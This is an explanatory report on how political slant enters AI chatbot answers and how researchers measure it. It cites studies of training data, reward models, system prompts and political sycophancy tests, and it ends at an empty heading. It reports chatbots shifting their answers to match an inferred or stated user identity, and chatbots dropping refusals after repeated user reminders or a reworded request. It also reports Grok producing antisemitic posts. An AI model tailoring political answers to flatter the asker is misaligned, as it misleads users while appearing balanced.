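# Political Viewpoints in AI Recommendations, and Whether Unfavoured Answers Should Be Permitted

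## What is a political recommendation by an AI, and whose positions are favoured?

A political recommendation is an AI answer that directs or nudges the user towards a party, candidate, policy or political judgement. People bring political requests to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, including "Which party fits my views?", "Is this tax cut good policy?" and "Rank recent presidents on this issue." Governments, majorities of the public, expert bodies and the companies that build chatbots often prefer one answer to another, and their preferences differ. The dispute is over whether chatbots should give answers that one of these groups dislikes, and who should decide.

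Some recommendations are explicit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), originally from the New York Times, describes a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options. This time Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman.

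Other recommendations are harder to see. A ranking of presidents on the economy depends on whether the model sorts by job growth or public debt, and the user may never notice that the model chose the measure. A reply about a tax cut can be entirely true and still favour the cut if it spends three paragraphs on growth and one line on the deficit. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* tests for this problem partly with everyday questions that look apolitical but can bring out a slant in framing or emphasis.

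Uneven emphasis can arise without anyone intending it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who compared two Senate candidates on immigration. ChatGPT listed the incumbent's positions in some detail but gave almost nothing for the challenger, explaining that it had found less material and did not want to assign the challenger generic party positions. That reason is defensible, but the voter still got a fuller picture of the incumbent. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may also pick out points that reinforce a user's existing leanings, leaving the user "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

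A chatbot can also favour a party through refusals alone, if it makes the case for that party but refuses to make it for the other. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, tested seven chatbots with two political quizzes. Asked to rate each US party from 0 to 100, nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or would not answer. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social media company Gab, gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Giving both parties 50 is also a judgement, that they deserve the same mark, even though it looks like abstention.

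### How a model comes to give an answer

A large language model, the system behind a chatbot, estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Political views appear in the model as probabilities. For example, after the words "The tax cut mainly helped", some continuations are more likely than others. People make choices at several stages that shift these probabilities.

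Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The training procedure adjusts the model to make the words that come next in a very large corpus more probable. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, describe the stages for OLMo 3, a model whose training data are public. Its main pre-training corpus is about four terabytes, mostly web pages, and takes up 90% of the pre-training computation. A smaller, more heavily filtered collection takes up the rest. At this stage, developers choose which sites to collect and which documents to throw away.

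Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The model learns first from example dialogues, then from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Training on these pairs makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. For OLMo 3, the two post-training datasets that Ceron and colleagues studied total under four gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the main corpus. Whoever writes the examples and judges the pairs influences whether the model declines to name a candidate, sets out both sides or takes a side.

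The developer, or another company deploying the model, can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation without retraining the model. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, used one system prompt to make OpenAI's GPT-4o support whatever the user already believed, and another to make it argue for a side drawn at random. Neither version changed participants' beliefs in true and false claims more than ordinary GPT-4o did. So a system prompt is easy to write, but its effect on users has to be measured separately.

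Many chatbots also search the web and compose answers from the pages they find, so the choice of sources matters. States United, a US organisation, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six states. Wikipedia was the dominant source for questions about candidates, and ChatGPT mentioned the state's own election website in only 39.4% of its answers. Outsiders can also try to influence what chatbots use. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists now publish more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points. But a narrow set of sources does not guarantee answers with the same political leaning. In the Brookings test, the only sources cited by Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, were a handful of conservative outlets, yet it scored left of centre on both quizzes.

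### Four meanings of "favoured position"

A favoured position is a political view that some authority or group prefers. The phrase means little until one says which group:

- The government line is the position that those in office hold or promote. It can change after an election, and a chatbot available in many countries faces many such lines at once.
- Majority opinion is the view of most people in some population. The majority in a user's town, country and continent may differ.
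- Expert consensus is the view of most qualified specialists. On some questions there is none, or two disciplines disagree.
- The developer's preference is the answer that the company or its owner wants from the product.

A change to Grok in July 2025 plainly showed a developer's preference. According to Brookings, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day a new version answered low birth rates. Other developers state a preference about how a model should answer. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) promises to monitor bias so that responses stay "politically neutral", and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) promises "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses".

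These preferences can conflict over a single request. Suppose a government proposes an income tax cut and says growth will pay for it. Most voters like the plan, but most economists who have studied it expect it to widen the deficit and advise against it. The company behind a chatbot wants it to stay neutral. If a user asks the chatbot whether the tax cut is good policy, "yes" would satisfy the government and most voters, "no" would satisfy most of the economists, and a survey of the arguments would satisfy the company. No reply would satisfy them all, so a rule against departing from favoured positions would forbid every reply unless it specified whose positions count.

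### Facts, values and mixed questions

The economists' forecast about the deficit in that example is a factual claim, which later budget figures can support or contradict. Their advice against the plan also depends on how much a wider deficit matters compared with lower taxes, which is a question of value. "Is this tax cut good policy?" is a mixed question because it involves both fact and value.

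When a chatbot contradicts the government on a question of fact, evidence can show whether the chatbot is right. A departure on values isn't an error in the same sense, so a critic can object only that the chatbot took a side, or that it did so without saying so. If a question involves both, the critic first has to separate the factual claims in the answer from the value judgements. For example, a government that objects when a chatbot calls a tax cut bad policy might be disputing the revenue estimate or the priority the answer gives to public services over take-home pay.

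In experiments by Luettgau and colleagues, participants researched climate change, immigration, criminal justice or COVID-19, and rated true and false statements separately from progressive and conservative opinions. Research raised belief in the true statements and lowered belief in the false ones. The same session also moved participants towards the progressive opinions, about as much with a chatbot as with a search engine.

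The border is also blurred in the text that models learn from. Ceron and colleagues give the example of a description of a country's tax system, which reads as plain information but becomes political if it is changed slightly to focus on the system's inefficiencies. They found that even human experts struggled to distinguish consistently between apolitical and politically neutral text.

The other two requests are mixed as well. Even though parties publish their positions, matching a voter to a party requires someone to decide which issues to include and how much each should count. Sometimes the user does this. An Atlanta libertarian in the Philadelphia Inquirer's story asked ChatGPT which candidate for governor was the most libertarian and, when it resisted, told it to go by voting history. It suggested Brad Raffensperger. Because the voter had supplied the value and the evidence to use,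 the model had a much narrower judgement to make than if he or she had asked, "Who is the best candidate?"

### Who can permit or forbid an answer

"Should this answer be permitted?" means different things depending on who would forbid the answer. A legislature or regulator can attach legal penalties to an answer or only warn the public, as the Dutch data protection authority did about chatbot voting advice in October 2025. A government can also set conditions for the models it buys, as the US executive order on "woke AI" does. These conditions bind only companies that want the contract, but a company may find it simpler to sell everyone the same model.

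Companies make most of the day-to-day decisions through training and system prompts. In the Brookings study, Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the researchers' quiz questions and added context about the debate, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often. The researchers took this as a sign that Anthropic might have added safeguards.

Users also influence whether a chatbot gives a political recommendation. When a chatbot refused, the Brookings researchers reminded it up to five times to pick one of the listed options, and nearly all the chatbots complied after one or two reminders. Only Gemini consistently refused. Taylor got past Claude's refusal by rewording her request, and a user who dislikes one company's restrictions can try another company's product. A company's ban on political recommendations may therefore stop only users who accept the first refusal.

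### How many people ask

The most cited estimate comes from Luettgau and colleagues, who surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in Britain in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of the 1,024 who used chatbots, 32% had used them before the election to research current affairs or political issues, or 13% of the whole sample. The researchers write "as many as" 13%, and this caution is warranted because researching current affairs is broader than seeking help with a vote. In the same survey, only 9% named chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks.

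Some newer surveys measure intended use, and others measure actual use. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports what 1,220 people expected to do before the Dutch election of October 2025. AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, extrapolates to 1.8 million people, but that is a tenth of the entire Dutch population, including children. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports the plans of 1,892 registered US voters. Two surveys from 2026 measured actual use. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll of Scots in the week before their parliamentary election. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on 5,273 US adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in mid-October; the age figures come from *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use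 AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the news site Fingerlakes1.com.

| Survey | What respondents reported | All | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoSoc, Netherlands, 2025 | Likely to ask AI for advice on candidates, parties or election issues | 10% | 17.2% (18–34) | 5.9% (55 and over) |
| caucusai, United States, May 2026 | Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% | 21% (under 35) | 8% (over 65) |
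| Luxton and colleagues, Scotland, 2026 | Used a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for | 7% | 13% (16–24) | not reported |
| Van Green, United States, October 2026 | Using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% | 11% (under 50) | 4% (50 and over) |

Of the Americans in Pew's 8%, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is roughly 3% of US adults. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide their vote in the midterms.

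*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.3 million real conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. It counted help with government forms as political, and the collections are not random samples of users. About 65% of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, while 9% expressed opinions or argued. In the largest collection, policy and legislation accounted for nearly 19% of political conversations. Elections and voting accounted for 4.8%, or about one in 600 of all conversations. On these figures, a question about a tax cut is more typical than one about which party to support.

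These counts leave out people who come across AI answers without seeking them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, whereas 13% get news from chatbots. In caucusai's poll, 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, but it is not known how many of those searches return an AI summary.

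## How do political viewpoints get into a model's answers?

Political viewpoints can enter a chatbot's answers through the text used for pre-training, the examples and ratings used for post-training, the instructions a company adds later, and the web pages the chatbot reads before it replies. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes. Few developers publish their training data, so the most detailed evidence about it comes from open models rather than from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

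### Political text in the training data

Ceron and colleagues measured the political content of the training data for three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because their training data do not overlap, so a political leaning common to all three could not come from one shared collection. After excluding code, mathematics and non-English text, they had about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each of six datasets.

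Two language models then classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered both non-political text, such as a sports report, and political text that took no clear side.

In the sample from Dolma 3, the main pre-training dataset for OLMo 3, 18,196 of 473,837 documents leaned left, or 3.84%. Another 10,260 leaned right, or 2.17%. Dividing 18,196 by 10,260 gives 1.77, so there were about 177 left-leaning documents for every 100 right-leaning ones. The remaining 94% were neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets:

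| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, post-training on pairs of answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |
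| SFT mix | OLMo 3, post-training on example dialogues | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |

The classifier's failure to detect some right-leaning text does not explain these ratios. On a test set of news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones. If it missed documents at the same rates in Dolma 3, correcting for those misses alone would raise the ratio from 1.77 to about 2.25.

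Neutral text mislabelled as partisan is a bigger worry, because there is so much neutral text. In the test set, the classifier labelled 14% of neutral articles as partisan, although recipes and match reports are probably easier to recognise as neutral than news articles. Ceron and colleagues also matched documents to 94 popular US news outlets. In Dolma 3, 84.6% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets, but this is weaker support than it sounds, since 74 of the 94 outlets lean left.

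To see which policies the text favoured, the researchers took eight issues, such as migration and welfare. For each issue they counted the documents in support (S) and those opposed (O), ignored the neutral ones, and calculated a stance score:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so its score is (839 − 217) / (839 + 217), or 0.59. An even split would score 0, and a negative score means more documents opposed the position than supported it. Free-market economic policy scored −0.49, with 397 documents in support and 1,153 opposed. Law and order was close to even, at −0.13.

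To score the models for comparison, the researchers gave them 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are online questionnaires that match voters with parties. They presented each statement in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

The stances in the data and in the answers matched closely. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the correlation coefficient r averaged 0.88, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they show no such relationship. The correlation was lowest for Pythia, at 0.66, which is not statistically significant because Pythia gave so many invalid answers.

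Each of these correlations uses only eight points, one per issue. The text is all in English, and AI classifiers supplied the labels. Ceron and colleagues note that correlation does not establish cause. In their results, the stance scores of the four pre-training datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2's answers would match Pythia's training data about as well as they match Falcon 2's own. Testing whether the data cause the answers requires an experiment that changes the data.

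### Experiments that change the data

Early work on this question is mainly of historical interest because it used models far smaller than today's. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pre-training of two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from news sites or Reddit. They gave the resulting models the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement quiz with an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small.

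*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3 further on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Musk's company xAI, and kept everything else the same. Each copy then debated simulated users of different political orientations, and the researchers recorded how often it ended up adopting the user's position. The smaller Qwen3 model originally gave way more often to users on the left, and it still did so after training on Wikipedia. After training on Grokipedia, it gave way more often to users on the right. In a larger Qwen3 model, training on Grokipedia largely erased the difference between users on the left and right.

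Only the text differed, so it must have caused the change. But the experiment measured how readily a model yields to pressure from a user, which may differ from the position it takes without that pressure. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, measured answers directly and found that as few as 6,400 documents of Chinese state-coordinated media made a Llama model more favourable to the Chinese government.

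Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further on new examples, can shift a model's political answers even when the examples are not openly political. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that leaned right, leaned left or were balanced. The answers named no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The right-leaning set still moved GPT-4.1 rightward on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning set moved it leftward. The average shifts were 0.19 and 0.17, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1.

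Ordinary business material had a similar effect. Fifty examples of workplace advice, on matters such as hiring and performance reviews, moved GPT-4.1 left by 0.15. The advice, in the style of a human resources consultant, tended to explain individual complaints in structural terms. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot for its personnel department could change what the chatbot says about criminal justice without anyone noticing. The balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Perhaps they were less balanced than intended, or GPT-4.1 started out on the left.

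The direction of these shifts is better established than their size. GPT-4.1 itself did the scoring, but Claude and Gemini models gave nearly the same results. The changes were much smaller on questions from public opinion surveys, which need no AI judge. There, the partisan score was 0.05 before the training, 0.01 after right-leaning training and 0.07 after left-leaning training. Google's Gemma 3 also moved less than GPT-4.1. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of generic training data, about half of the leftward shift remained, and a smaller share of the rightward shift.

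### What post-training adds

Post-training can add a slant through example answers, the preferences of the people who rate answers, and what the developer chooses to reward.

OLMo 3's example dialogues have the highest ratio in the table above, though they contain little politics. Only 523 of nearly 145,000 documents leaned right. Stereotypes, discrimination and inclusive language are among the most common topics in the political documents, so examples meant to keep the assistant from offending people may account for part of the tilt.

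Raters influence a model through comparisons. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer they chose. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. (Some developers skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.) Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the formula that commonly links scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

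P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If the reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, the probability that a rater prefers the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If raters choose one side's framing 73% of the time, then, the reward model learns to score that framing one point higher. Training pushes the chatbot towards that framing whenever a similar question comes up, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

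In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used three open reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using material such as science questions, and removed the political examples they found. In 11 of 12 cases, these models also scored left-leaning statements higher. On tax, however, both sets of models scored right-leaning statements higher.

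Training on plain facts may have favoured the left because left-leaning statements in the test set were more accurate on average, or because pre-training had already linked the language of factual text with left-leaning positions. Fulay and colleagues checked for leftover political content and for differences in style, and neither explained most of the effect.

Yang got a different result when comparing seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and groups with more extreme political ideologies ranked low. UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant appear in both studies, so the methods probably explain much of the difference. Fulay and colleagues compared opposing partisan statements, while Yang compared the spread of answers to 493 questions, some of which concern science or personal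 relationships rather than party politics. It would therefore be too simple to summarise the two studies as showing that raters are left-wing.

Developers also decide what to reward. Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that training for harmlessness and honesty must produce a left lean. But a developer can reward balance too. Anthropic says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it has rewarded answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views.

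### Which stage matters more?

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) attribute models' political leanings to post-training. They compared base models from three families, which had only been through pre-training, with their post-trained versions. Each model answered 46 policy questions from a large survey of US voters, and the researchers used its answers to place it on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about 4. The base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 were near the centre, and the base version of Llama 3.1 was at −1.73. After post-training, all three were around −2.75.

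Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model already had its political leaning. Training on example dialogues raised the correlation between the training data and the model's answers only from 0.91 to 0.96.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A correlation measures the pattern of stances across issues, not their strength, so doubling every score would leave r unchanged. Base models also answer quiz questions erratically, which pulls their averages towards the centre. The likely explanation is that pre-training supplies most of the pattern and post-training makes the model express it more consistently. Aldahoul and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The base models they tested gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the post-trained versions were about as consistent as strongly partisan voters.

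The evidence for this account is still limited. OLMo 3 is the only model in Ceron and colleagues' study with public data for both pre-training and post-training. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which tested an earlier OLMo on 32 US Supreme Court cases, found no significant correlation between the model's leanings and its post-training data. This is weak evidence either way, since one post-training dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the other for only 10.

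A model's answers also depend on the form of the question. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and post-trained versions of a smaller Llama 3.1 model complete 84 sentences freely. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained version described the Medicare proposal neutrally and set out arguments on both sides of the abortion question. So models from one family lean left when they have to pick "support" or "oppose" but sound balanced when they can write freely, and both behaviours seem to come from post-training.

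Tam also examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Earlier work had found a direction in these activations that separates tweets by Democratic members of Congress from those by Republicans. The 84 prompts spanned a range of 1.75 along this direction in the base model but only 0.40 in the post-trained model. The comparison is rough because the direction came from the post-trained model. But the direction was still present after post-training, and the earlier work had shown that pushing the activations along it could make the model produce partisan text again. This evidence suggests that post-training teaches the model to write in a balanced way without removing its partisan associations, which other inputs might revive.

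### Instructions and sources added later

After training, a company can still change what users see. Besides system prompts, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* lists classifiers that block a request before it reaches the model and filters that alter an answer before the user sees it. A refusal may therefore have nothing to do with the model itself.

Anthropic uses its system prompt to tell Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and prefer neutral terms. The company reports that such instructions can make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. Businesses that build products on Claude can write different instructions, so two chatbots that use the same model may handle politics differently.

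In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers prompted seven open models to imitate people from 200,000 invented descriptions. The descriptions changed the models' positions on the Political Compass Test, and larger models moved further. Graham and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning by putting five of their economics answers into GPT-4.1's system prompt. The prompt achieved most of the shift that fine-tuning did on economics questions, but usually much less on other subjects. This gives a company that wants to change answers on only one topic some reason to prefer a prompt, since it usually affects other subjects less and can be undone by deleting it.

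When a system uses web search, it gives the model passages from the pages it finds, along with the user's question. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on territorial disputes, retrieving a country's state media moved answers towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which target foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

Truth Search scored left of centre despite its conservative sources. Details in the Brookings study suggest that this was because many of the sources had little to do with the question, and so could hardly change the answer. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, for example, Truth Search cited one article on public broadcasting and others on subjects such as education and the Chinese Communist Party.

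### Gemini's images and Grok's instructions

In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis, America's Founding Fathers and US senators from the 1800s, often showing people of colour in groups that were entirely or almost entirely white. Conservatives saw a "woke" agenda. Brookings suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias during training. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that its tuning to show a range of people had failed to account for cases where a range was clearly wrong. Variety is a reasonable default for a request such as "a person walking a dog", which leaves the person's appearance open, but it produces historically false pictures of German soldiers in 1943.

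Grok's owner, Elon Musk, has publicly complained about particular answers. He says he wants Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking", and he has often objected that chatbots, including his own, are too left-wing. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts. In July, the published prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI removed the instruction. That same week, Musk promised to fix Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation.

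The New York Times asked the May and July versions of Grok a set of political questions. According to Brookings, Grok's answers to more than half of them moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely cause, but xAI was also changing the system prompt in the same period, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two effects. The shift was uneven. In Brookings' own tests, Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test but was classified as an "establishment liberal" on a Pew Research Center quiz.

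Truth-seeking does not explain the new answer about Western civilisation. Evidence alone cannot show that low birth rates are a bigger threat than misinformation, because the comparison requires first judging which harms matter most. Musk may sincerely have thought the first answer foolish, but changing it replaced one set of priorities with another.

### When is a slant intended?

Musk singled out an answer he disliked, and the next day's version gave a different one, which is about as clear a sign of intention as an outsider could find. Google meant Gemini to show a variety of people, and the historical falsehoods were a side effect, though a few historical test prompts would have exposed them. Nothing in the findings of Ceron and colleagues suggests that anyone aimed for OLMo 3's ratio of 1.77 left-leaning documents to each right-leaning one. The developers' filters seem to have left the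 overall direction of the web's political writing much as it was.

A slant that nobody planned can also become intentional later, if the developer measures it, understands where it comes from and accepts it by releasing the model anyway. This is increasingly common because companies now test their own models for slant. Anthropic, for example, has reported assessments of political bias for each of its models since February 2025.

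An outsider can measure a model's political slant by asking it questions, but can't tell from the answers alone whether anyone intended that slant. The fifty examples of workplace advice used by Graham and colleagues could come from a consultant with no political purpose or from someone who wants to move a model left without attracting attention, and the resulting model would be the same. To find out, the outsider would need the company's instructions to raters, its system prompts and the results of its internal tests, and companies publish only some of these.

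## Which way do models lean, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Most tests place most large language models left of the political centre. How far left depends heavily on the test, and some models score as left-wing on a questionnaire but centrist when researchers ask them to vote on actual laws. The answers also change with the language of the question and what the model infers about the person asking.

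### How the main tests work

The simplest test is a fixed questionnaire. Researchers ask a model whether it agrees with each statement in the Political Compass Test, for example, and add up the answers. Most early studies, from 2023 and 2024, worked this way, and most reported a left lean. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) cites two from 2023. One placed ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. The other found that leading models answered survey questions more like educated, liberal Americans than like the general public.

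Researchers know how real voters answered survey questions, so they can check whose answers a model's resemble. Törnberg and Schimmel use a measure called Wasserstein distance, which counts how many answers would have to move, and by how many steps, to turn one set into another. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose". Democrats choose them 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time, and Republicans 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. A model answers "favour". To match it, 65% of Democrats would have to move one step and 5% two steps, which adds up to 0.75. For Republicans, the total is 1.35. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 3, gives 0.25 and 0.45, so the model's answer is closer to the Democrats'. "Strongly favour" would also be closer to theirs. Counting the questions on which a model is closer to each party therefore shows how often it leans one way, but not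 how extreme its answers are.

Other researchers have models vote on parliamentary motions or referendums and compare their votes with real parties' positions. This can cover thousands of issues, but the model still has to pick "for" or "against", which users rarely ask it to do. Writing tasks are closer to everyday use. Researchers request essays, speeches or social media posts and classify each text by the side it takes. The classification is the weak point, because another AI model usually does it.

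### The answers depend on who seems to be asking

Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to adapt answers to what the user seems to want to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether this affects their answers to political questionnaires. In April 2026 they gave six models the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. They collected 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

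When the researchers gave the models no information about the asker, all six leaned left on all three instruments. Their answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of the survey questions, and on 70% to 77% of the 500 questions that divide the parties most. Without changing the questions, the researchers then added one sentence before each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

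In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked each model which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| What the model learned about the asker | Answers closer to Democrats (range across the six models) | Model thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

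The conservative sentence moved every model to the Republican side on the survey questions. On the Political Compass, five of the six models crossed the midpoint, and GPT-4o stayed on the left. The average shift towards a conservative asker, measured by Wasserstein distance, was about eight times the shift towards a progressive one.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already answer as if the asker leans left. In a separate check, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format as the reason. If so, part of the measured left lean comes from tailoring answers to suit the presumed asker.

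These results make it hard to believe that each model has one fixed political position, because a sentence about the asker can move its answers from one side of the political midpoint to the other. A score from the usual anonymous prompt is also a poor guide to how a model will answer someone it identifies as conservative.

But the models' baseline lean to the left isn't just an artefact of the test. One reason is that agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 of the Political Compass's statements and the left-wing answer to 20, so a model that mildly agreed with everything would land slightly to the right, at about +0.26 on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right). The six models all scored on the left, between −1.23 and −0.42.

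There is also evidence against the idea that models lean left mainly because they assume a professor is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel described the asker as a student doing civics homework, an "ordinary American" answering a survey, or a retiree who had received a survey in the mail. The student description made no difference. The other two moved answers to the right by about 0.03 in Wasserstein distance, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. If the models leaned left mainly because they tailored their answers to academics, the retiree description should have had a much bigger effect. A left-leaning model might also name the Democratic answer as the expected one because it is the answer the model is most likely to give.

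The lopsided shift also has simpler explanations. A model that already sides with Democrats on 75% of questions has little room to move further left. A model could also treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but they argue that it doesn't fully explain the shift, partly because the models that started furthest left also moved furthest right (r = 0.80). That argument is weak because the same pattern would appear if every model ended up imitating the same conservative.

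Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effect of telling a chatbot who you are from the effect of telling it what you think. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items, each with evidence for both the left and the right. Some prompts included a profile of the user taken from Pew's political types, some a first-person opinion, some both, and some neither. Three AI judges scored the commentary from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

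Profiles had more effect on Kimi K2.5, and stated opinions had more effect on Llama 3.3. Kimi's comments differed by 15.8 points between right-wing and left-wing profiles, while Llama's differed by only 4.6. When users stated an opinion, Llama moved 10.3 points toward their side and Kimi moved 5.2 points away from it. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore miss most of Kimi's sycophancy. When a committed conservative's profile was paired with a left-wing opinion, Kimi moved right, in line with the profile.

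Profiles also made comments look one-sided less often than stated opinions did. The judges flagged 18% of ordinary comments for treating one position as the only defensible one, compared with 38% when the user gave an opinion and 30% when the model had a profile of the user. So a user whose chatbot has guessed their politics may get a slanted answer that still reads as balanced.

Fu and colleagues found large shifts, up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Their news items were balanced, which probably gave the models more room to move left than partisan survey questions do. The exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain because GPT-4.1 wrote the test material and, in a check of 100 responses, the AI judges' scores correlated only moderately with people's (r = 0.63).

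### Questionnaires and actual votes

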